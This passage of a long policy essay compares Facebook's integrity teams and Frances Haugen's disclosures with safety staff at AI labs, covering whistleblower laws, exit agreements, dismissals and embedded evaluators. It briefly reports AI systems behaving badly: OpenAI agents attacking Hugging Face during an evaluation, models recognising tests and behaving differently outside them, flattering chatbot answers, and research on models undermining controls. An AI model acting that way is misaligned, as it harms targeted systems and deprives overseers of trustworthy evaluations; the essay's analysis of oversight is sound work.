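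None of these laws clearly covered what Haugen gave the Journal. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect employees who leak to the press. A Facebook spokesperson called the documents "stolen", and Whistleblower Aid began raising money from the public to prepare for a lawsuit. Facebook never sued, and AIWI recounts that some lawyers thought a suit would only have made the backlash worse. Haugen therefore depended on Facebook deciding that she was too popular to sue over the most influential part of her disclosure, and a less famous employee could not count on the same decision.

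### What the disclosures changed

There is no public record of the SEC penalising Facebook over the complaints. AIWI credits Haugen's evidence with contributing to the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, but both were under way before she went public.

The European Union and Britain were already planning to regulate platforms before Haugen's disclosures. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the Journal's first story. The proposal required the largest platforms to assess the risks they posed to society and to give approved researchers access to data. The British government announced its plans in 2019 and published a draft bill in May 2021, and the parliamentary committee that questioned Haugen that October had been set up to examine that draft. She gave legislators vivid examples and may have made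 them more determined to act.

Haugen told Hendrix's audience she was especially proud that Europe had passed whistleblower laws. The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in October 2019, before her 2021 disclosures, so at most she helped with the national laws that later put it into effect.

The disclosures influenced legislators more directly in the United States but led to fewer new laws there. The senators who had led Haugen's hearing introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it that session. Another bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have given researchers access to platforms' data. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

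State investigations and lawsuits were the clearest legal consequence. A group of attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, two months after the Journal's article about teenage girls, and more than 40 later sued. Many attorneys general had already objected that May, before the leak, to a planned Instagram for children, though. Facebook paused that product in late September, after the articles appeared but before Haugen testified. The Federal Trade Commission's attempt in 2023 to stop Meta from making money from children's data is hard to credit to Haugen, because it rested mainly on alleged breaches of an earlier privacy order.

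Haugen's evidence seems to have had the most effect where officials were already working on a bill or had a law they could enforce. That is a discouraging precedent for someone worried about a danger no legislature has yet addressed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection, and that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage.

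The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. The letter also asked them not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. This last request was the most ambitious, since it would have protected much of what Haugen did. As a concession to the companies, staff would have to try those other routes first once they existed.

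The letter was not binding. OpenAI's retreat also left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place, and these can restrict a former employee almost as much, because someone who can call a company reckless but can't describe the test results that persuaded them will have trouble convincing anyone.

### Which laws protect AI staff

The table sets out the main laws and proposals.

| Law | Status | Who is covered | Which concerns |
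|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No special protection for staff, who rely on the state's labour law | Under the labour law, illegal conduct and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety |
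| EU whistleblower directive | Extended to breaches of the EU's AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Introduced in May 2025, still a proposal in August 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law and "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, health or national security |

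SB 53 protects safety staff who report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and do not have to show that the company has broken a law. SB 53 also bans contracts, including exit agreements, that would prevent such a report. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about its reports every quarter.

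However, the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. If a researcher concluded that a chatbot would contribute to 60 suicides next year, in 60 separate conversations, this part of the act would not protect a report about it, because each death would be a separate incident. Most of the harms that Facebook's integrity teams studied would also fall outside this part of the act, as would the objections to ChatGPT's adult mode.

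The act also does not cover most of a company's employees. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, would probably not have counted as a covered employee because he worked on pretraining. Haugen's case suggests why this matters, since much of what she copied came from teams she had never belonged to.

New York's general labour law is broader in some ways than California's AI law, because it covers any private employee and any sufficiently serious danger to public health or safety. But someone in San Francisco can't normally use it. The European directive goes further in that it can protect a person who speaks to the press, if official channels have failed or the public faces imminent danger. It would probably do little to help an American employee of an American company.

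### When a danger breaks no law

Traditional whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. "A Right to Warn" argued that such laws were of little use to its signatories, because many of the risks they feared involved conduct that wasn't yet illegal. For example, even if OpenAI's researchers had believed that nobody knew how to control the next model, no law in 2024 would have stopped the company from training it.

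New duties on developers partly close this gap. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law. But employees have to guess how a regulator will interpret a vague duty, and a wrong guess could end their careers.

The federal bill deals with the gap more directly, by covering substantial and specific dangers as well as illegal acts. Long-term safety staff might still struggle with the word "specific". A researcher who finds that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen can describe exactly what is wrong, but one who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a future model is describing a danger that is very large but not specific. The bill would therefore protect people best when the danger is already easy to demonstrate. Some limit of this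 kind is reasonable, because a law that protected the disclosure of any worry would leave companies unable to keep secrets.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 put its staff in a position closer to Haugen's. Sarbanes-Oxley now covers them, and the company has to make regular public statements to investors. If Anthropic told shareholders that it ran a certain test on every model before release, an employee who knew it had released a model without it could report a possible false statement to the SEC, even if skipping the test broke no safety law.

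While OpenAI remains private, its staff have less material for an SEC complaint, mainly because they lack a large body of formal public statements to compare with the internal record. They do have some protection. Fraud rules apply to private share sales, and Dodd-Frank protects people at private companies who report to the SEC. The rule on confidentiality agreements also applies, and in 2023 the SEC fined a privately held energy company over its exit agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements on similar grounds.

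Securities law is still an odd way to police dangerous AI. It punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company that warns investors its models might cause a catastrophe has not misled them. An AI company's prospectus lists so many risks that an employee may struggle to find one the company has concealed. A false statement must also matter to a reasonable investor, and some serious harms, especially to people who aren't customers, might hardly affect the share price.

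### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. All three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

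OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, and it has not published the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the three broke an important rule or whether OpenAI punished them for being too open with an auditor. Both could be true, since an employee whose job is to share information with an outsider will eventually have to judge what is too sensitive to share.

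SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his version is right, because the act does not protect disclosures to METR. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so that work has not ended.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator can publish a company's problems without anyone leaking them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for an exercise of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies did not redact anything important to its conclusions.

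Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see the evidence and share their conclusions.

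The first big test came within weeks. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They looked at internal data, held about 15 interviews and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

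A committee of British MPs then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report (White, 2026). She said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and she accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be useful to every rival. But readers have to trust METR's judgement. They have some grounds to, because METR took no payment for this work apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it told readers how much was missing. Anthropic also had little reason to want the finding exaggerated, because it was unwelcome. Even so, METR reported almost no important redactions in the spring but lost most of its best evidence in the autumn, when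 its subject was much closer to the company's trade secrets. Evidence about how fast AI is improving itself is likely to remain commercially sensitive, so the same problem will probably recur.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their agreements have different terms, and OpenAI can ask for both redactions and delays to publication. The table compares two of these agreements with Anthropic's.

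| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety evaluations |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within agreed categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
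| Other limits | No veto over findings | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. But Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can halt a launch, so giving it an unredacted report could matter more than publishing a longer one. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits what the public can learn, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

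Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's rule about employees' remarks, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), matters most to someone with a concern. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitoring system to meet a deadline, Apollo has to find proof elsewhere or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account. The request might also reveal who had talked to Apollo. There is a fair reason for the rule, since employees can be mistaken and a company should not have to answer for gossip, but after the October dismissals an engineer might well say nothing.

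Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps too far to reach a definite finding. Apollo could make this complaint in public, which is a point in the agreement's favour. Facebook's integrity staff had no permitted way to tell the public that executives were limiting their work.

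The agreements so far mostly concern how models behave and whether safeguards detect it, whereas Haugen's most revealing documents showed who had refused a proposal and why. An evaluator with employee-like access might come across a memo like Anna Stepanov's, but nobody has announced an assessment of how often executives overrule their safety staff. The companies also offer this access voluntarily and could offer less next year. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

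## Which features of Facebook carry over to AI labs

Writers have compared Facebook with AI companies since at least 2021, when VentureBeat looked at how AI ethics staff at Facebook and Google had fared. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, worried that such companies would hire the most talented researchers and then muzzle them. The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* argues that people trying to make AI safe face many of the problems that integrity workers have faced for years. Zoë Hitzig used Facebook's broken promises to predict what advertising would do to OpenAI.

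The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Facebook on ten separate features, because a lab can resemble Facebook in some ways and differ in others. Meta also develops AI, and more of Facebook's record applies to it because Mark Zuckerberg still controls the company.

| Feature | Facebook's integrity teams | Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Executives, and Zuckerberg in the biggest disputes | Chief executives and other senior leaders | Carries over |
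| Corporate control | Nobody could outvote Zuckerberg | A nonprofit or a trust can replace directors | Partly |
| Outside scrutiny | Mostly leaks | Safety reports, outside evaluators and some new laws, but few records of decisions | Partly |
| Cost of a safety proposal | Usually lost engagement | Usually lost time, computing power or ground to rivals | Partly |
| Benefit to the product | Executives rarely saw one | A more reliable model is easier to sell | Does not |
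| Measuring harm by experiment | Often possible | Possible for some harms to current users, hardly at all for catastrophes | Partly |
| Undoing a release | Quick, though some effects lasted | Quick for a model on the company's own servers, impossible for a stolen one | Partly |
| Political exposure | Mostly complaints that safety measures were biased | Complaints about bias and, increasingly, about danger | Partly |
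| Leaders' beliefs | Leaders disputed that the product did much of the harm | Leaders say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe | Does not |
| Replacing safety staff | Departures did not visibly slow the company | Specialists are scarce, but departures have not stopped launches | Partly |

### Who decides, and who can stop them

As at Facebook, safety staff at AI labs advise, and someone responsible for the whole business decides. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide what the company may release. This arrangement makes some sense, because a team that could block anything and had no other responsibilities would probably block too much. But it means safety staff have to persuade people who are also thinking about revenue and competitors.

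Unlike Facebook, both labs have a body above the chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can replace most of the board. Neither is publicly known to have stopped a model that the chief executive wanted to release, so it is hard to judge how much these powers would help a researcher who has been overruled.

### What outsiders can see

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. In this respect, outsiders see less of the labs than they saw of Facebook. A reporter could open a Facebook account and see what the company recommended, but nobody outside a lab can try a model that the lab uses only internally.

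OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety reports and have let outside evaluators into their offices, whereas the public learned about Facebook's internal research mainly through leaks. But the secrecy around decisions still carries over. Outsiders know little more about which proposals the labs' executives refuse than they knew about Facebook's refusals before Frances Haugen's disclosures.

AI companies may also face more legal risk than social media platforms. Carozza and Nossel (2025) wrote in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that legal experts largely agree chatbots will not get the legal protection that platforms have for users' posts. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety staff, is more cautious. It describes the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot.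 A federal judge treated the chatbot's output as a product rather than protected speech, but the parties settled in early 2026, and higher courts have yet to rule on the question.

These two views are compatible, because when a company loses a legal protection, a lawsuit can go ahead but the company may still win. The risk of lawsuits should give a lab's lawyers a reason to side with its safety staff. It also gives them a reason to keep staff from writing down awkward research, as Meta's lawyers and communications staff tried to do after the leak.

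### What a safety proposal costs

For many proposals, Facebook could run a test and measure within a few weeks how much engagement fell. At AI labs, the drawback is more often a delay or the use of computing power, and the harm from a delay depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Lab executives therefore have a vaguer objection than Zuckerberg had in April 2020, but it is no weaker, because staff cannot easily run a test to disprove it.

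Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, offers a simple model of such disputes in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In it, a developer cares less about a danger than its safety staff do, but will make concessions up to some limit. If the developer trades efficiently, it adopts the measures that remove the most risk for what it gives up.

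Suppose a company will accept ten days of delay. Staff propose a two-day measure that removes 4 units of risk, a six-day measure that removes 6, and a 30-day measure that removes 20. The company adopts the first two and refuses the third, so staff get two of their three proposals but only a third of the risk reduction they asked for.

Facebook fits this model fairly well. The measures it kept after the 2020 election were mostly narrow and barely reduced activity. But the model assumes that the company makes efficient trade-offs, and Facebook took years to stop rewarding angry reactions, even though the change turned out to do it no measurable harm.

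In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who runs Redwood, considers what staff could do with very little support. He imagines a careless AI company where only ten employees worry seriously about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. These ten could get measures adopted only if the measures needed few resources and did not make anyone else's work harder, because colleagues would otherwise have them reversed. He sometimes pictures the group having 3 per cent of the company's computing power.

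A commenter with experience at Google replied that "approximately zero useful things" make nobody's work harder. One possible exception was checking records of the company's internal AI use after the fact. The commenter thought the group would probably get closer to 0.3 per cent of computing power, though even that might be enough for useful research. Another commenter pointed out that 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI's Superalignment team ever received.

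Facebook's experience supports the commenters. A proposal that is easy for the people who make it can still burden the people it affects. Limiting how many people a user could invite to a group was technically simple and didn't need a large budget, but it slowed the growth team's work, and the team asked to end it.

### When safety also improves the product

Customers will pay for some of what safety researchers at AI labs produce, because a model that follows instructions and reports honestly on its work is both safer and more useful. Facebook's integrity teams mostly lacked this advantage, since few users would have paid more for a feed with fewer false stories. The demand for safer, more useful models probably made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

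The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. A company would probably have done much of this work anyway to satisfy customers, so safety staff can't take all the credit for it. Users also sometimes like what harms them. When OpenAI tested a more flattering version of ChatGPT, users preferred it, which put staff with doubts in much the same position as Facebook's integrity teams.

### What staff can measure

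Facebook's integrity staff often lost arguments even when they had good evidence. For example, Zuckerberg refused to reduce the weight of predicted reshares across the whole feed, although the change had worked in tests. Experiments measured a proposal's drawbacks as well as its benefits, so executives had a precise reason to refuse.

Evidence helped staff in some cases. They had strong figures to support the ban on recommending political groups, and the ban survived. But good data was not enough unless executives also cared about the result.

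Staff who study chatbots lack some of the tools that Facebook's staff had. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, platforms learned to find harmful posts by how they spread, because words and images were easy to disguise. A misinformation classifier might depend little on a post's content and mostly on how fast people were resharing it. Most conversations with a chatbot involve one person, so there are no reshares to count, although AI companies can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts.

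Facebook's staff thought measures that slowed all fast-moving posts were easier to defend, because nobody had to judge what a post said. AI lab staff who want a chatbot to stop giving a certain kind of answer usually have to argue that the answer itself is bad, which invites more disagreement inside the company.

Catastrophes are harder still to measure, because staff are trying to prevent something that has never happened. Labs have useful tests of whether a model will help with a weapon or ignore its instructions, but these only measure how the model behaves in a test, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Labs also can't experiment on models that don't exist yet, though these may be the ones that worry staff. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former AI lab employees, reports that before Jacob Coxon resigned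 from Anthropic, he was frightened by what he expected the next models to be able to do.

Experience won't settle such arguments either. Suppose that each time a company releases a model without a certain safeguard, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. The company could do this 100 times and still have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. By then its executives would probably regard those who kept warning them as alarmists, though every warning had been correct. A Facebook executive who ignored a warning about misinformation could at least see the figures get worse.

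### Whether a release can be undone

Facebook could change a ranking formula or switch off a feature within days. OpenAI can do the same with a model that runs on its own servers, and it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT in about 24 hours. So for most everyday harms, the labs can correct a mistake as quickly as Facebook could, if someone notices it and is willing to act.

At both Facebook and AI labs, some effects remain after the company fixes the problem. People who met in a Facebook group could stay in touch after the company removed it, and changing a chatbot's model does not cure a person who became delusional while talking to it. The labs also face a problem that Facebook did not. If someone steals a model's weights, the company can never get them back, and none of the safeguards on its servers apply to the copy.

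A launch review may also come too late at an AI lab. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any decision about releasing them, whereas Facebook's integrity teams could usually assume that danger began at launch. Safety staff at a lab therefore need influence over how the company trains, tests and uses a model internally, and these decisions may never come to a formal vote.

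### Political pressure

Facebook's public policy team often blocked safety measures because the measures would have affected conservative publishers more than liberal ones. AI companies can have the same problem when a chatbot answers questions about politics. But a safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon doesn't obviously favour either party, so staff who work on catastrophic risks should face this problem less.

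Some of the political pressure on AI companies now favors safety measures, so the fear of politicians that gave an executive a reason to refuse a safety proposal in 2020 could be a reason to accept one in 2026. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that after Coxon resigned, public attention to AI risk surged and the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions attempts to pass laws that would suspend AI progress until the federal government can oversee it.

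Relying on this would be unwise, because political attention shifts and governments also want their own country's companies to win the AI race. Carozza and Nossel noted that in December 2025, President Trump issued an order to override state AI laws in favour of a national approach that did not yet exist.

### Leaders who already believe in the danger

Facebook's executives generally denied that their product was to blame for the harms staff described. According to Benton, however, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Safety staff at these companies therefore need less evidence to convince their leaders that a danger exists, which partly makes up for the difficulty of measuring it.

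AI companies and their safety staff can agree about the danger and still disagree about the remedy. In a speech at the United Nations, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio complained that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Since the companies already accept that a model might be dangerous, staff now have to show that a particular delay or safeguard would help, given what everyone else is doing.

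Some critics doubt that the leaders act on their beliefs. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) said he was unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he thought that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary, and that Anthropic falls short. He also complained that when a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei's closest answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

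According to 不懂经, former AI lab employees also described leaders who listened carefully, promised to change and then did not act. The employees had known about the risks when they joined, but they lost trust in the people in charge. Similarly, Facebook's integrity staff "didn't join Facebook because we were big fans of the company," one person familiar with their work said in The Week's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen wasn't the only frustrated Facebook employee*. They joined because they thought they could make it better, and changed their minds about its leaders over time.

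Leaders' beliefs are still the clearest difference between the two kinds of company. Anthropic delayed its next model and moved staff to safety work, which would be hard to explain if its leaders thought as Facebook's did. But the companies' actions appear to differ less than their leaders' beliefs.

### How hard safety staff are to replace

In theory, AI safety researchers have more bargaining power than Facebook's integrity staff had, because there are fewer of them. Fortune (2024) put the highest pay packages for experienced AI researchers and engineers at about $10 million. It suggested that a commitment to safety was also becoming a way to attract them, citing Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to much the same job at Anthropic.

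Facebook's integrity workforce was much larger than the safety teams at AI labs. When at least four people left important integrity jobs within a few weeks, each writing a critical farewell post, the company responded by citing its "massive integrity investments" and its growing team, according to BuzzFeed News. That response would be less convincing from a lab whose long-term safety team had 25 people.

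But scarcity gives staff power only if the company badly wants what they do. OpenAI has lost many of its best-known safety researchers since 2024 and has kept releasing models, and in 2026 it dismissed three more members of its safety organisation. Losing its best people at training models would presumably affect a lab sooner.

Leike's move also complicates the usual argument for staying, which is that a less careful person will take the job. He continued his research at a rival lab. When a researcher moves from one lab to another, the first may become less careful, but the research continues.

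### How much a leak can show

This comparison takes Facebook's record at face value, but the record is not a fair sample. Employees whose proposals succeeded had little reason to write angry memos about them. Haugen was looking for evidence of harm when she chose what to copy, and she gave the documents to a select group of reporters, who chose what to report. New America's *Meta's Missteps* explains that she did this to avoid the damage an unredacted release might do, and that much about how Facebook handles hate speech and misinformation went unreported as a result. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab built FBarchive to let the public explore the documents, which helps correct for the reporters' choices but not for Haugen's.

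Suppose that integrity staff made 200 proposals, and leaked documents show that the company refused ten of them. If every refusal leaked, the company refused 5 per cent of the proposals. If only one refusal in 12 leaked, it refused 120, or 60 per cent. The ten documents would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether refusal was rare or normal.

A leak that includes some accepted proposals is more informative, but only if one can guess how much more likely refusals were to leak. Suppose a leak shows ten proposals that executives refused and five that they accepted. Two thirds of the leaked decisions are refusals, but if a refusal was four times as likely to leak as an acceptance, the company refused only one proposal in three.

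There is also an error in the other direction, because staff drop some ideas they expect the company to refuse. If they dropped 100 such ideas before making their 200 proposals, and were right that all would be refused, a company that formally refused only ten proposals would have blocked 110 of 300 ideas, or 37 per cent.

Nobody outside Facebook knows how many proposals its integrity staff made or how many of them executives accepted. The list of 63 emergency measures from 2020 is the nearest thing to a full count, but it covers one unusual episode, and the public has details of what happened to only about a dozen of the measures. Any claim that Facebook usually refused its integrity staff, or that it rarely did, is therefore a guess.

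The documents are much better evidence of why executives refused proposals than of how often they did. Anna Stepanov's memo records that Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of engagement, and that remains true however many other proposals he approved. The reasons matter more for AI labs than the refusal rate, because each reason can be checked against the labs' circumstances, whereas Facebook's rate is little guide to a different company's.

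A future leak from an AI lab might have a different bias. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192* that testers looking for security flaws got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages in October 2026. Someone who stole the whole archive would have the accepted proposals as well as the refused ones, though a thief might publish only the embarrassing parts.

No leak could show what Facebook would have been like without integrity staff. In October 2021 Facebook reported that hate speech's share of views had fallen by almost half, but nobody knows how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Carozza and Nossel point out that even X under Elon Musk, who calls himself a free speech absolutist, has continued to remove child exploitation and harassment. This suggests that law, advertisers and ordinary decency would have led Facebook to do some of this work even without integrity staff. The evidence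 is weak, though, because Musk took over a company whose earlier staff had already built much of the system for removing such content.

### What trust and safety workers advise

Trust and safety is the technology industry's general name for work like that of Facebook's integrity teams. Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on it at TikTok, set out five lessons for AI companies. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, advises them to:

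- make experts such as psychologists and child development specialists part of the teams that make decisions
- consider safety from the first stages of design, because adding it later costs more and works less well
- publish test results, including failures, before someone leaks them
- assume that any widely used product will do unexpected harm, and watch for it
- involve the people most likely to be harmed in designing the product

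This is good advice, and several cases support it. OpenAI's tests missed a problem with flattery that a few of its testers had sensed, and Meta's chatbot rules became public through a leak. But Facebook had already done a fair amount of what Vykhrest recommends. It employed specialists, ran experiments and found many of its problems early, but its integrity teams mostly lacked the authority to insist on fixes. Vykhrest's first lesson comes closest to addressing this, because she wants experts to take part in decisions and not just give advice. Even that might not be enough, since Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved the rules that let chatbots flirt with children.

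Carozza and Nossel put more weight on outside advice. They are members of the Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions about content, so they are not neutral when they praise Meta for creating it. They want users to be able to object to what a chatbot tells them and, in severe cases, to reach a human being. They also think the labs' rules are too thin. Meta's published rules for its AI ran to just over three pages, compared with about 80 for its social media platforms, and OpenAI's to about 1,000 words. (The second figure seems to leave out the much longer guidelines that OpenAI publishes for how its models should behave.)

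Their most useful warning is that consultation can become "window dressing". They criticised OpenAI's council on well-being because its advice was not binding and all but one of its members came from North America. The council later warned against erotic conversations in ChatGPT, but OpenAI kept developing them for months. According to 不懂经, Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss the morality of its models but would not explain how their views affected its decisions. One of the thinkers wondered whether the company just wanted to borrow their credibility.

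*Speed-Running Content Moderation* draws on the content moderation tradition but disagrees with part of it. For 15 years, platforms argued about whether each post should stay up or come down. A chatbot writes a new answer every time, so its developers can ask what a good answer would be. The essay therefore recommends spending most of the effort on training the model to use good judgement, with filters as a last resort. The author works for a company that sells evaluations of such judgement, but the argument is sensible. The approach also suits safety staff, because product managers will more readily accept a better answer than a blocked one. It offers less help against a model that shows good judgement in tests but behaves differently elsewhere.

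Social media companies also learned to share information, but Vykhrest recalls that they spent years dealing with Islamic State posts before setting up a shared database for identifying terrorist content. AI companies could set up a similar database for attacks and accidents. But the agreement many safety researchers most want is one to slow down together, and Benton warns that companies could currently be sued under antitrust law for making it.

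### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio did some of the research that made modern AI possible and trained many of the people who now build it. In October 2026 he asked them to leave the leading companies if safety was their priority. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had ignored warnings about his own work for years because he wanted to keep doing it. He did not condemn those who stay, and he granted that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with releasing the next model.

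Bengio also quoted Coxon, who described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues. Many had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own part of it as safe as they could. Bengio's warning was also an open attempt to recruit them to places such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

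A problem with his call is that the people most likely to answer it already worry about safety. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom take catastrophic risks very seriously. If 50 of those 100 leave, along with 10 of the others, the lab loses 6 per cent of its researchers but half of the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision, which would make it slightly slower and much less careful.

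Bengio could reply that losing those people matters little if they rarely change anything. They might also change more by leaving than they did by staying. Coxon's resignation drew far more public attention than an internal memo would have, although such resignations may get less attention as they become more common.

The fullest case for working inside came from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies risks from AI. He published it almost a year before Bengio's letter, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, went through the objections one by one:

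- Anthropic may do more harm than good by speeding up the race. He thinks it probably does more good, but is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful company.
- People outside the companies may be better placed to slow AI down. He answers that a slowdown only buys time to make AI safe, so someone has to do that work, and that companies can help by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.
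- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He accepts this as a real cost and is joining anyway.
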